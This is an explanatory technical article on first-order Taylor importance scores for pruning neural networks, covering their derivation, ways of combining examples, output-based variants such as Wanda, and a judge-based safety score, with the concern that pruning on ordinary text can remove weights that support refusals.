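# First-order Taylor importance scores for pruning, and why they can miss weights that matter for safety

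## What does it mean to score the importance of a weight?

Pruning means setting some of a neural network's weights to zero, or deleting whole groups of them, usually to make the network smaller and reduce the computation needed to run it. Most methods choose which weights to remove by giving each weight an importance score, which estimates how much the model would change without it. Much of the literature calls this score "saliency". First-order Taylor scores are a widely used family of importance scores. Each one is the product of a weight and a gradient, so a single gradient computation yields a score for every weight in the model.

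Researchers who study the safety of language models also use these scores to look for the weights behind a specific behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. But engineers who prune models usually compute the scores on ordinary text, which contains few harmful requests. A weight that matters only for refusals can therefore get a low score, so engineers may delete it.

### Weights, activations, loss and gradient

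A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. The simplest kind of layer multiplies a list of incoming numbers by a grid of stored numbers, called the weight matrix, and then applies a fixed function to the result, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Each number in the grid is a weight, and the numbers a layer passes on are its activations. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with the input. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, which take up about 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each, according to the survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021).

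The loss is a number that measures how far the model's output is from a target answer. For a language model, the target is usually the next word, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 99% gives 0.01. The gradient of the loss contains one number per weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. A forward pass through the layers computes the loss, and then one backward pass, from the last layer to the first, computes the whole gradient. Training repeats both passes many times, each time moving the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

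Computing a score that uses activations or gradients requires data. The small set of examples used for this is called the calibration set. In *SNIP*, Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) used only 100 images of handwritten digits for some experiments and 128 small photographs for others. They point out that their score depends on the data and the loss as well as the weights, so it measures importance for whatever task the data and the loss define. For a language model, that task is usually predicting ordinary text, which serves as a stand-in for utility, the model's general ability. Researchers also measure utility with standard benchmarks.

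### Single weights, heads and channels

The smallest unit an engineer can prune is a single weight, which is one entry in a matrix. Other methods delete larger units, such as a whole row or column, a channel (in an image network, the map that one filter produces as it slides over the picture), an attention head, or an entire layer. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, have several attention heads in each attention layer. The heads work in parallel, and each computes its own weighted average of information from the words in the text.

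Cheng, Zhang and Shi (2023) explain in *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* that deleting heads or channels leaves a smaller ordinary network, which runs faster without special hardware. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed half the heads of BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, and the smaller model processed up to 17.5% more examples per second, though the gain was only 2 or 3% with small batches. Setting scattered weights in a matrix to zero doesn't by itself make the network faster, because the machine still multiplies by the zeros unless special software or hardware skips them. Some NVIDIA chips can exploit a compromise called the 2:4 pattern, in which at least two of every four consecutive weights are zero.

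Papers use the word "neuron" to mean different things. For Hoefler and colleagues, removing a neuron means removing a row or column of a weight matrix. In some work on image networks, a neuron is a filter, and in some papers on AI safety, it is a single weight. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has almost 17 million weights, so "removing 1% of the neurons" could mean deleting 41 rows or zeroing about 168,000 weights scattered across the matrix.

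### The exact test and its price

The most direct way to find out what a weight does is to take it away. Set the weight to zero, leave everything else alone, run the calibration set through the model again, and record the change in the loss:

$$\Delta L_j = L(\text{weight } j \text{ set to zero}) - L(\text{all weights in place})$$

We then put the weight back and repeat the test on the next one. A large positive value means the model does worse without the weight. A value near zero means the model hardly needs the weight on these examples, though it may need it on others. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) call this test the "oracle" and judge scores that take less compute by how closely they agree with it.

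Michel and colleagues removed attention heads from a translation model one at a time and measured the change in BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations, rather than the change in loss. Only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder (the part that processes the source sentence) changed BLEU by a statistically significant amount when removed, and in 4 of those 8 cases BLEU rose.

Molchanov and colleagues examined whether a pruning method should start with the parts whose removal improves the model. They ran the exact test on all 4,224 feature maps of VGG-16, an image network that they had trained further to distinguish 200 bird species. They then pruned the network twice, once by the signed change in loss, so that the maps whose removal lowered the loss went first, and once by the absolute size of the change. Pruning by absolute size kept accuracy higher. They attribute this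 to large changes adding up to instability, even when each change is favourable on its own. In a later paper, *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) squared the change, which also discards its sign.

Testing every weight in a large model this way would take too long. A network with $m$ weights needs $m + 1$ passes over the calibration set, one for the intact model and one for each weight. *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1990) called the procedure "prohibitively laborious", and the network in that paper had only 2,578 free parameters. At one second per pass, that network would take 43 minutes and GPT-3 would take about 5,500 years, and one second is optimistic for a model of GPT-3's size. Heads and feature maps are few enough to test one by one, which is why the exact results above all concern groups of weights.

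Even exact results for every weight would not fully show the effect of pruning, because the test removes one weight at a time and pruning removes many. Two weights can back each other up, so that deleting either one alone does nothing but deleting both does damage. Ruling this out would require testing every combination, and for the feature maps of VGG-16 there are $2^{4224}$. In 2019, Molchanov and colleagues tested every combination of the 16 filters in the first layer of a small image network. They compared the best combination with the one found by removing the filter that could be removed with the least harm, retesting the rest, and repeating. When they removed only a few filters, the best combination was not significantly better. This is mildly reassuring, though 16 filters are far fewer than billions of weights.

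Michel and colleagues pruned attention heads once in order of their exact individual effects and once in order of a gradient-based estimate. Surprisingly, the estimate produced better pruned models. One likely reason is that they measured each exact effect with all the other heads in place, which was no longer true after they had removed dozens of heads. The exact test is the natural reference for what one weight does, but it is not always the best guide to removing many.

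*A Taxonomy of Channel Pruning Signals in CNNs* (Persand, Anderson and Gregg, 2019) sorts scores that take less compute by the information they require. The simplest use only the weights, and pruning removes those closest to zero. Hassibi and Stork objected in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1993) that small weights can be necessary for low error. For example, a weight of 0.1 that multiplies an activation of 50 adds 5 to the next layer's input, while a weight of 2 that multiplies an activation of 0.01 adds only 0.02. Other scores also use activations, such as the Wanda score, which is the size of a weight times the norm of the activations that enter it. Gradient-based scores also require a loss, and therefore target answers. Persand and colleagues compared 396 ways of scoring channels and found that gradient-based scores usually did better than those based on weights alone.

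The gradient is attractive because it takes less computation than the exact test. One forward and one backward pass over the calibration set give the derivatives for all weights, whereas the exact test needs a separate pass for each weight.

### Two uses of one score

To compress a model, an engineer deletes the lowest-scoring weights first and stops when the model is small enough or its utility starts to suffer. Researchers also use the scores to look for the weights that produce a particular behaviour. They compute the scores on examples of that behaviour and treat the highest-scoring weights as candidates. They can then delete these weights to see whether the behaviour disappears, or protect them while compressing or retraining the rest of the model.

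Work outside safety has already used scores in this second way. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) applies the SNIP score to image networks to find the weights that preserve one chosen feature. *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning* (2023) computes the head score of Michel and colleagues separately for each of several tasks and prunes the most important heads for each task, whereas the original work pruned the least important. Both papers keep the original formula for their score and change only the data and which end of the ranking they use.

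A score can be good enough for compression and still fail to identify the weights behind a particular behaviour. In compression, a few misjudged weights do little harm as long as overall utility holds up, and retraining can repair some of the damage. Le Cun and colleagues deleted about 60% of their network's parameters and, after retraining, got nearly the same performance. It is harder to show that particular weights are responsible for refusal. A high score on examples of refusal does not show that a weight serves refusal specifically, because the weights a model needs to read any request or write any grammatical sentence will also score high on those examples. Safety-critical weights are those whose removal changes safety behaviour much more than it changes utility, so finding them requires measuring both effects.

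### From small networks to language models

In *Skeletonization* (1989), Mozer and Smolensky defined the relevance of a unit (a whole neuron) as the network's error without it minus the error with it. Calculating this for every unit took too much computation, so they approximated it with a derivative. In one of their example networks, one unit handled a general rule and another handled the single exception to it. The exception unit scored far lower, so it would be removed first. They mention that Yann Le Cun had independently developed a similar procedure for single connections. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, however, Le Cun and colleagues argued that the gradient is close to zero once training has converged, so they dropped the first-order term and based their score on second derivatives. Molchanov and colleagues returned to first-order scores in 2016 to prune feature maps in image networks,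 and extended the approach in 2019. By then, Lee and colleagues had designed SNIP to prune single weights before training starts. Hoefler and colleagues trace SNIP's score back to Mozer and Smolensky, but Lee and colleagues stress that the older score kept the sign of the derivative and so picked out the units whose removal hurts least, whereas SNIP ranks weights by the size of their influence in either direction. Michel and colleagues applied the method to attention heads in 2019 and noted that their score was equivalent to the 2016 Taylor score. Pruning was later extended to large language models, with methods such as SparseGPT. Lee and colleagues had tested SNIP's score on untrained image classifiers, but it became the loss-based score that safety researchers use most on trained language models.

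## How is a loss-based score derived?

The exact test compares the loss at a weight's trained value with the loss when the weight is set to zero. Loss-based scores estimate the loss at zero from the slope of the loss at the trained value, instead of measuring it. SNIP, the 2016 and 2019 Taylor scores and the attention-head score are all versions of this estimate. They differ mainly in how they treat the estimate's sign and how they combine many examples.

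### From the exact test to weight times gradient

Let $w$ be the trained value of one weight, $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to it, and $h$ the curvature, which is the rate at which $g$ itself changes as the weight increases. A Taylor expansion approximates the loss near $w$ by a parabola with that slope and curvature. If the weight moves by $d$, then

$$L(w+d) \approx L(w) + g\,d + \tfrac{1}{2}\,h\,d^2$$

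Removing the weight means moving it by $d = -w$, so the predicted change in loss is

$$\Delta L \approx -w\,g + \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2 h$$

Dropping the curvature term leaves $-w\,g$, the first-order Taylor score. The gradient alone would give only the effect of a small change in the weight. Multiplying by $w$ accounts for the weight's distance from zero.

In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues gave an exact expression for the error in the first-order estimate when an activation is removed. The error is half the square of the activation, times the curvature of the loss at some point between the activation's current value and zero. If the curvature stays the same, doubling the activation doubles the first-order term but quadruples the error. They neglected the error mostly because it takes too much computation, and partly because they expected it to be small in networks that use ReLU, the function that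 replaces negative values with zero. According to Cheng and colleagues, the first-order expansion is the most common way to estimate a change in loss for pruning.

The first-order estimate can have the wrong sign, even in a model with two weights. The model's output is $y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, with weights $w = (2, 0.5)$ and input $x = (1, 2)$, so $y = 3$. The loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(y-t)^2$ and the target $t$ is 2.5, so the output is 0.5 too high and the loss is 0.125. The gradient for each weight is the error times the input, which gives 0.5 for $w_1$. The first-order term for removing $w_1$ is $-2 \times 0.5 = -1.0$, a predicted drop in loss of 1.0. This is impossible, since the loss is only 0.125 and cannot go below zero. Removing $w_1$ actually lowers the output to 1 and raises the loss to 1.125, an increase of the same size as the predicted drop.

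The slope is correct at $w_1 = 2$, where a small decrease reduces the loss. But the best value for this target is 1.5, and setting the weight to zero goes far past it. The curvature term accounts for this. Here $h = x_1^2 = 1, so the term is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 4 \times 1 = 2.0$, and the two terms add up to $+1.0$. This result is exact because the loss in this example is a parabola. In a real network, the second-order estimate is also an approximation.

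### The gate form

Lee and colleagues derive the first-order term differently. They multiply each weight $w$ by a gate $c$, which is 1 when the connection is present and 0 when it is removed. They let $c$ take values in between so that the loss has a derivative with respect to it. By the chain rule, that derivative at $c = 1$ is $w\,g$. Removing the connection changes $c$ by $-1$, so the predicted change in loss is again $-w\,g$.

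Lee and colleagues subtract the two losses in the opposite order, which flips the sign, but they then discard the sign anyway. The SNIP score of weight $j$ is

$$s_j = \frac{|w_j\, g_j|}{\sum_{k=1}^{m} |w_k\, g_k|}$$

where $g_j$ is the gradient of the average loss over the calibration set. The denominator is the same for every weight, so it has no effect on the ranking.

For a single weight, expanding the loss in the gate gives the same numbers as expanding it in the weight itself. This holds at second order too, because the second derivative with respect to the gate is $w^2 h$. Alizadeh, Tailor and colleagues (2022), in *Prospect Pruning*, nevertheless describe the gate as the better way to approximate removal. The gate derivative does improve on the gradient alone, which lacks the factor $w$, and Lee and colleagues warn against confusing the two.

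The gate is more useful for larger units. Mozer and Smolensky had already attached one to each unit in 1989, as a coefficient that multiplies the unit's output. The coefficient always stays at 1, so they call it "just a bit of notational convenience". Multiplying a unit's output by $c$, before any nonlinear function, has the same effect as multiplying all its incoming weights and its bias (a constant the unit adds to its sum) by $c$. The derivative with respect to the gate is therefore a sum:

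$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c} = \sum_s w_s\, g_s = \sum_i a_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i}$$

The first sum is over the unit's weights, including the bias, and the second is over the activations $a_i$ that the unit produces. An engineer can therefore score a whole channel using the values and gradients of either its weights or its activations.

For a feature map with $M$ activations, the 2016 score of Molchanov and colleagues is

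$$\Theta = \left| \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} a_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i} \right|$$

They compute it separately for each example and then average. The head score of Michel and colleagues has the same structure:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \mathrm{Att}_h(x)^{\top} \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial\, \mathrm{Att}_h(x)} \right|$$

Here $\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$ is the output of head $h$ on example $x$, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over examples. The scale of such scores varies with depth, so both groups divide each score by the norm of all the scores in its layer.

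The head score is still in use. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (Li, Tai and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline for a method that keeps some heads but fixes the pattern of words they attend to. When the two were compared after a longer period of ordinary training, pruning by the head score gave better next-word predictions than fixing the patterns. The score is limited because it depends on a head's output and not on how the head produced it. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) notes that two heads with very different attention patterns can get similar scores if their outputs are similar.

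In 2019, Molchanov and colleagues compared two ways to score a filter from its weights, $\left(\sum_s w_s g_s\right)^2$ and $\sum_s (w_s g_s)^2$. If a filter has two weights whose first-order terms are $+3$ and $-3$, the first formula gives 0 and the second gives 18. The Taylor expansion supports the first, because deleting the filter removes both weights at once and their effects on the loss partly cancel. But the first formula agreed very poorly with the exact test when a filter had many weights. They attributed this to average gradients approaching zero at the end of training, and used the second formula when they did not use gates.

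The gate's position also strongly affects how well the scores match the exact test. Many image networks follow each convolution with batch normalisation, which rescales every channel to a standard spread and then applies a learned scale and shift. Molchanov and colleagues compared gates placed before and after this step in ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network. For the first convolution in each block, the scores' rank correlation with the exact test was 0.955 with the gate after batch normalisation and 0.275 with the gate before it. This is probably because the rescaling undoes any small shrinking of the channel, so the derivative with respect to an earlier gate is close to zero even when the channel is important.

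### What the sign means

If $-w\,g$ is positive, the loss is predicted to rise when the weight is removed, so the weight is helping on these examples. If it is negative, the loss is predicted to fall. Most scores since *Skeletonization* use absolute values or squares. As Persand and colleagues point out, this changes the goal of pruning from finding the removals that give the lowest loss to finding those that individually change the loss least, in either direction.

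Lee and colleagues dropped the sign for a reason specific to untrained networks. They argue that a connection with a strong effect in either direction has to stay so that training can adjust its weight. That reason doesn't apply to a model that won't be trained further. In a related point, Alizadeh and colleagues criticise SNIP for ignoring the training that follows pruning. They write that such scores would estimate the right thing if the aim were only to remove weights without affecting the loss.

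A better reason to ignore the sign in trained models is that removing the weights with the most negative scores first tends to destabilise the network. The 2016 experiment with exact losses on VGG-16 suggested this, and in 2019 Molchanov and colleagues found something similar with estimated losses when they pruned ResNet-18 using the curvature score from *Optimal Brain Damage*. The squared scores agreed well with the exact test, but pruning by the signed scores, as the 1990 paper prescribes, left the network performing poorly without retraining. Some of the curvatures were negative, so the method removed those feature maps first.

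Taking the absolute value of a score discards its sign, which matters when looking for the weights behind a particular behaviour. On examples where a model refuses a request, a weight that supports the refusal and one that works against it can have the same absolute score, although deleting them would push the model in opposite directions. The sign could in principle separate the two. But the two-weight model shows that the sign is reliable only when the curvature term is small compared with the first-order term, and a first-order score doesn't measure curvature.

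### Four ways to combine examples

Each example $x$ in a calibration set gives its own first-order term $u_x = -w\,g_x$, where $g_x$ is the gradient on that example. Authors have combined these terms in at least four ways.

We add a second example to the two-weight model, with the same input but a target of 3.5. For this example, the output is 0.5 too low instead of 0.5 too high, so every gradient changes sign. Over the two examples, the terms for $w_1$ are $-1.0$ and $+1.0$, and those for $w_2$ are $-0.5$ and $+0.5$.

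| Combination | Formula | Used by | $w_1$ | $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | $\mathbb{E}[u_x]$ | Mozer and Smolensky | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute value of the mean | $\lvert\mathbb{E}[u_x]\rvert$ | Lee and colleagues | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of absolute values | $\mathbb{E}\lvert u_x\rvert$ | Molchanov and colleagues, 2016; Michel and colleagues | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Mean of squares | $\mathbb{E}[u_x^2]$ | Molchanov and colleagues, 2019, on small batches | 1.0 | 0.25 |
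| True increase in average loss | | | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The first two methods give both weights a score of zero, although removing $w_1$ raises the average loss from 0.125 to 2.125. SNIP takes the absolute value only after the contributions of the two examples have cancelled. The mean of absolute values ranks the weights correctly but gives a ratio of 2 to 1 between them, when the true ratio is 4 to 1. The mean of squares gives the correct ratio in this example. Michel and colleagues found it "crucial" to take the absolute value for each example, because otherwise large positive and negative contributions would cancel in the sum.

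The absolute value of a mean is never larger than the mean of the absolute values. A low mean of absolute values therefore guarantees that the average first-order change is small, but the absolute mean can be low even when the changes on single examples are large. *Entropy Meets Importance* uses this inequality to derive an upper bound on the loss increase from removing several heads. The bound is the sum of the heads' scores plus a curvature term, which can be larger than that sum. When we remove $w_1$ from the two-weight model, the first-order changes average to zero and the entire loss increase of 2.0 comes from curvature.

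Averaging squares instead of absolute values gives more influence to the examples with the largest effects. Suppose one weight has a first-order term of 1 on each of 100 examples, while another has a term of 10 on one example and 0 on the other 99. The two weights have the same mean square, but the second weight's mean absolute value is only a tenth of the first's.

Some methods compromise between averaging over all examples and treating each example separately. Li and Bhaskara (2025), in *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning*, average the gradients within each class of images and then take the absolute value for each class. In their toy example, a neuron that detects whiskers may be very important for cats but hardly matter for other classes. Using the highest class score as the neuron's overall score was too sensitive, because a single class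 could inflate it, and overall accuracy fell.

The 2019 method of Molchanov and colleagues is another compromise. It averages the gradient over a small batch of examples, squares the result, and then averages over batches. If the terms $u_x$ have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and each batch has $B$ independent examples, the expected score is

$$\mu^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{B}$$

With one example per batch, the score is the mean of the squares, and with very large batches it approaches the square of the mean. When $\mu$ is close to zero for every weight, batch size should hardly affect the ranking, because increasing it divides every score by about the same number. With batches of 256, a size used for large image networks, the mean contributes more to the score than the variance does once its absolute value exceeds a sixteenth of the standard deviation.

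This may explain why computing gradients separately for each example didn't improve the score, though they had expected it to. In ResNet-101, a 101-layer network, the score's rank correlation with the exact test across all layers was 0.965 with batch averages and 0.944 with separate gradients. In another network, DenseNet-201, it was 0.932 with batch averages and 0.944 with separate gradients. The switch to separate gradients also changed how they combined the weights within a unit, so these differences can't be attributed to the gradients alone.

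### Does the gradient vanish after training?

Le Cun and colleagues dropped the first-order term in *Optimal Brain Damage* because the average gradient is close to zero once training has converged. They also ignored interactions between weights and assumed that the loss was roughly a parabola. This left only the curvature term:

$$s_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w_j^2\, h_j$$

In the two-weight model, this gives 2.0 for $w_1$ and 0.5 for $w_2$, which are exactly the true increases in loss. It is less accurate when both weights are removed together, because the loss then rises by 4.5, while the two scores add up to only 2.5. In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork disputed the assumption that weights don't interact. Le Cun and colleagues had made that assumption because the full table of interactions had 6.5 million entries even for their small network. For GPT-3, the table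 would have about $3 \times 10^{22}$ entries.

Alizadeh and colleagues repeat the argument about vanishing gradients, and use it to explain why SNIP needs only first derivatives before training while older methods for trained networks need second derivatives. The argument is correct for the signed mean and for the absolute value of the mean. On a trained model, the original form of SNIP measures what remains after gradients from different examples cancel, which can depend heavily on which examples are in the calibration set.

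The argument fails for scores that remove the sign before averaging. An average gradient of zero does not mean that every example has a gradient of zero. In the two-weight model, one example pulls the output down and the other pulls it up with equal force, and training stops where these pulls balance. Molchanov and colleagues made this point in 2016. The first-order terms average to zero, but they still vary from example to example. If they follow a normal distribution around zero, then

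$$\mathbb{E}|u_x| = \sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\,\sigma$$

The mean of absolute values measures spread, so a weight scores high if individual examples produce large gradients for it, even when those gradients cancel out across examples.

Squared scores are also related to curvature. When the mean is zero, the mean of squares is the variance, which Molchanov and colleagues identified in 2019 with a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. This matrix measures how strongly a model's predicted probabilities depend on each parameter. If those probabilities match the data, the Fisher information equals the average curvature of the loss. The mean of the squared first-order terms then estimates $w^2 h$ without second derivatives. This estimate is twice the *Optimal Brain Damage* score, so it ranks the weights in the same order. This is why the mean of squares gave the correct ratio in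 the table.

The estimate depends on the model still making errors. If the two targets were 2.9 and 3.1, the mean-square scores would fall to 0.04 and 0.01, although removing the weights would do as much damage as before. If both targets were exactly 3, every score in the table would be zero, an extreme case of saturation.

### What the scores cost to compute

Once the backward pass has produced the gradient, multiplying it by the weights takes almost no extra computation. Michel and colleagues note that computing their head score is therefore no slower than training on the same data. An engineer who retrains the model while pruning it already has the gradients.

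Scores that use curvature take more computation than first-order scores, and how much more depends on the implementation. Le Cun and colleagues found a way to compute the diagonal second derivatives with about as much computation as the gradient. In the 2016 implementation by Molchanov and colleagues, curvature scores took 30 times as long as first-order ones and made the whole pruning process 3 times slower. They said a different implementation might be only 50% slower. In 2019 they left curvature out of their experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, because it needed too much memory. The survey *Structured Pruning for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) describes first-order scores as much faster than second-order ones, with a slightly larger drop in accuracy.

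Scores that take an absolute value for each example can need much more computation than SNIP's original formula. A normal backward pass adds up the gradients of the examples in a batch, and the separate gradients can't be recovered from the sum. An implementation can instead process the examples one at a time and add each absolute value to a running total. This needs only one extra number per weight, but it loses most of the speed gained by processing examples together. Storing all the separate gradients at once is rarely possible for a large model. Each gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights, so 128 of them for GPT-3 would need about 45 terabytes at 16 bits per number.

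Heads and channels largely avoid this problem. Their scores use only the activations and their gradients, which a backward pass already computes separately for each example. BERT has 144 heads, so each example adds only 144 numbers. The mean of absolute values is therefore a natural choice for heads and feature maps, but takes extra work for single weights.

Even a single backward pass can be difficult for a large model, because the machine must keep the forward pass's activations in memory until the backward pass has used them. *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) describes gradient computation and memory as a high overhead that earlier improvements have not removed. For language models, Li and Bhaskara propose a variant that estimates the first-order score from forward passes alone, so it needs no more memory than running the model. Such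 estimates are noisy, and Li and Bhaskara also propose a way to reduce the variance.

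## How do scores based on the model's output differ?

Output-based scores estimate how much the model's output would change if weights were removed, so unlike loss-based scores, they don't need a target answer. Loss-based scores also shrink towards zero when the model already gives the target answer with near certainty. Researchers measure the change in output at a single layer, in one number computed from the model's final output, or across all the probabilities the model gives to possible next words.

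### Change at a single layer

A layer computes each of its outputs as a weighted sum of its inputs, $y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j$. Setting $W_{ij}$ to zero changes $y_i$ by $-W_{ij}\,x_j$ and leaves the layer's other outputs alone. The sum of the squared changes over all the tokens (words or parts of words) in the calibration set is

$$\sum_t (W_{ij}\,x_{j,t})^2 = W_{ij}^2\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2^2$$

where $x_{j,t}$ is input $j$ at token $t$, and the norm $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of its squares. Taking the square root gives the Wanda score, which Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced:

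$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

This score is exact for one weight at one layer, since a linear layer has no Taylor error, and computing it takes only a forward pass.

The two-weight model from the previous section is a layer of this kind. Removing $w_1$ changes its output by 2, and removing $w_2$ changes it by 1. Squaring these changes and halving the results gives 2.0 and 0.5, the true increases in average loss. The output changes don't depend on the targets, so they stay the same when both targets equal 3, even though every loss-based score is then zero.

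Sun and colleagues designed the Wanda score to account for a few activations that are about 100 times larger than the rest in language models with more than about 6 billion weights. A small weight can have a large effect when it multiplies one of these activations. They removed half the weights in the linear layers of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta. Average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 54.2% when they chose the weights by Wanda score, and to 46.9% when they chose them by size alone.

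The score is no longer exact when several weights in the same row of the matrix are removed together. If two inputs are always equal and their weights are $+1$ and $-1$, each weight can have a high Wanda score, yet removing both doesn't change the output. SparseGPT accounts for such interactions with a table of how the inputs vary together. Sun and colleagues show that SparseGPT's score becomes the square of Wanda's if the table keeps only its diagonal and a small stabilising constant is zero. They describe Wanda as a revival of *Optimal Brain Damage* that uses the layer's output in place of the training loss.

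The Wanda score also takes no account of what later layers do with the output. The chain rule makes the difference from a loss-based score precise. On one token, the gradient of the loss with respect to $W_{ij}$ is $\delta_i\,x_j$, where $\delta_i$ is the gradient with respect to output $y_i$. The loss-based score is therefore

$$|W_{ij}\,x_j| \cdot |\delta_i|$$

The first factor is the Wanda score for that token, and the second measures how strongly the loss depends on output $i$. All weights in a row share the second factor, so on a single token the two scores rank those weights in the same order. Over many tokens the rankings can differ, because the loss-based score gives more influence to tokens where $\delta_i$ is large, while a token's influence on the Wanda score depends only on the size of its activations.

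Sun and colleagues compare weights only within a row and remove the same share from each row. This avoids comparing weights across outputs that may differ greatly in importance, but an output that strongly affects later layers loses as many weights as one that barely affects them. They found this consistently better than comparing weights across a whole layer in language models, but not in image classifiers. *Wanda++* (2025) adds gradients from a region of the model to the score, and cites earlier work in which first-order gradients improved on Wanda.

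Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *D²Prune*, object that the Wanda score reflects the amplitude of the output rather than the true pruning error. For a single weight the two are the same, so this objection applies only when several weights are removed. Their more serious objection is that the score assumes the layer's inputs will look the same in use as they did in calibration. In LLaMA-2-7B, they found large differences in activation norms between the calibration text and the test tasks. They added terms for this shift to the Taylor expansion and report about 10% lower perplexity, a measure of next-word error, than with an expansion in the weights alone. However, they assume that each input shifts in proportion to its calibration value, so an input that is close to zero on ordinary text but large on a rare kind of request would get almost no correction.

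### One number from the final output

A gradient can take the later layers into account without a loss. We choose a number $f$ that depends on the model's final output and use it in place of the loss:

$$s = \left| w\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w} \right|$$

One choice of $f$ is a difference between logits, the raw scores for each possible next token that a model converts into probabilities. To study refusal, $f$ could be the logit of a word that opens a refusal minus the logit of a word that opens a compliant answer. This difference keeps growing as the model becomes more confident, whereas a probability levels off near 1. But the difference covers only the words chosen to define it.

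*Memory Aware Synapses* (2017) bases its scores on the squared norm of the whole output. The method estimates which weights should stay close to their current values so that a model can be trained on new tasks without erasing what it learned before. *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024) contrasts it with elastic weight consolidation, an earlier method for the same purpose that uses the task's loss and the Fisher information.

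*Memory Aware Synapses* uses the gradient without multiplying it by the weight, because it measures the effect of small changes to a weight rather than its removal. In the two-weight model, the squared output is 9 and its gradients are 6 for $w_1$ and 12 for $w_2$, so $w_2$ is more sensitive to a small change. Multiplying by the weights gives 12 and 6, which reverses the order. Removing $w_1$ changes the squared output by 8 and removing $w_2$ changes it by 5, so the scores multiplied by the weights give the right order for pruning.

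The method gives low importance to weights that affect the output only for inputs unlike the training data. This suits the method's purpose, because those weights can then be trained on something new, but it is a problem for an engineer who wants to keep rare behaviours intact.

Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *High-Fidelity Pruning for Large Language Models*, choose the entropy of the output distribution:

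$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$. Entropy is zero when the model assigns all the probability to one token and highest when all tokens are equally likely. They argue that the usual loss depends only on the probability of the correct token. If pruning moves probability from one plausible alternative to another, the loss stays the same even though the model's predictions have changed.

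The entropy score for a hidden unit in a transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, is the average absolute value of its activation multiplied by the gradient of the entropy. After 20% of LLaMA-2-7B was removed without retraining, average accuracy on ten benchmarks was slightly higher with the entropy score (53.1%) than with the ordinary loss (52.6%). At 30%, the figures were 47.3% and 46.8%. The output distribution also stayed slightly closer to the original, with a distance of 0.353 against 0.362 at 30%.

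However, a low entropy score doesn't guarantee that the distribution stays the same. Entropy measures how certain the model is, not which answer it favors, so a model that refuses with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1 has the same entropy as one with those probabilities swapped. This may rarely matter for ordinary text, but for refusal, researchers want to detect exactly this change.

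### A judge's rating: Expected Safety Impact

A number tied more directly to safety is the rating that a second model gives to the first model's answers. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, define the expected safety value $S(\theta)$ of a model with weights $\theta$ as the average, over harmful requests and the model's own answers, of the probability that a judge model assigns to the answer being safe. Their Expected Safety Impact score for weight $i$ is

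$$\mathrm{ESI}_i = \left| \sigma(\theta_i)\,\frac{\partial S(\theta)}{\partial \theta_i} \right|$$

where $\sigma(\theta_i)$ is a standard deviation that stands for the typical size of a change in the weight.

The judge rates text, which a model produces by choosing one token after another. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves every choice the same and occasionally flips one, so the rating has no useful gradient with respect to the weights. Qi and colleagues solve this with Gumbel-Softmax, which adds random noise to the logits, divides them by a constant called the temperature, and converts the results into proportions, one for each token in the vocabulary. At a low temperature, one token gets nearly all of the total, so the proportions closely resemble a definite choice but still vary smoothly with the weights.

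The judge has its own vocabulary, so a matrix matches tokens that represent the same text in both models, with a 1 for each matching pair and a 0 everywhere else. The gradient of the judge's rating passes back by the chain rule through this matrix and the soft tokens to the first model's weights. Tokens without an exact match in the judge's vocabulary contribute nothing to the gradient.

The rating's advantage over a loss on given refusals is that it doesn't depend on one particular wording. If changing a weight makes a model refuse in different words, its loss on the original refusal may rise considerably while the judge still rates the new answer as safe. But the judge's mistakes also affect the score. Qi and colleagues obtained similar results with two different judges, which is some reassurance, though both could make the same mistakes.

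This score differs in kind from the others because it uses $\sigma$. Qi and colleagues argue that multiplying by the weight assumes that weights change in proportion to their size, and that using the gradient alone assumes they all change equally. They take $\sigma$ from the model checkpoint, the saved copy of the weights. The checkpoint has only one value for each weight, so $\sigma$ has to describe a group of weights, presumably the matrix containing the weight. In that case, all weights in a matrix share one $\sigma$, so their order within the matrix depends only on the gradient, and $\sigma$ affects only comparisons between matrices.

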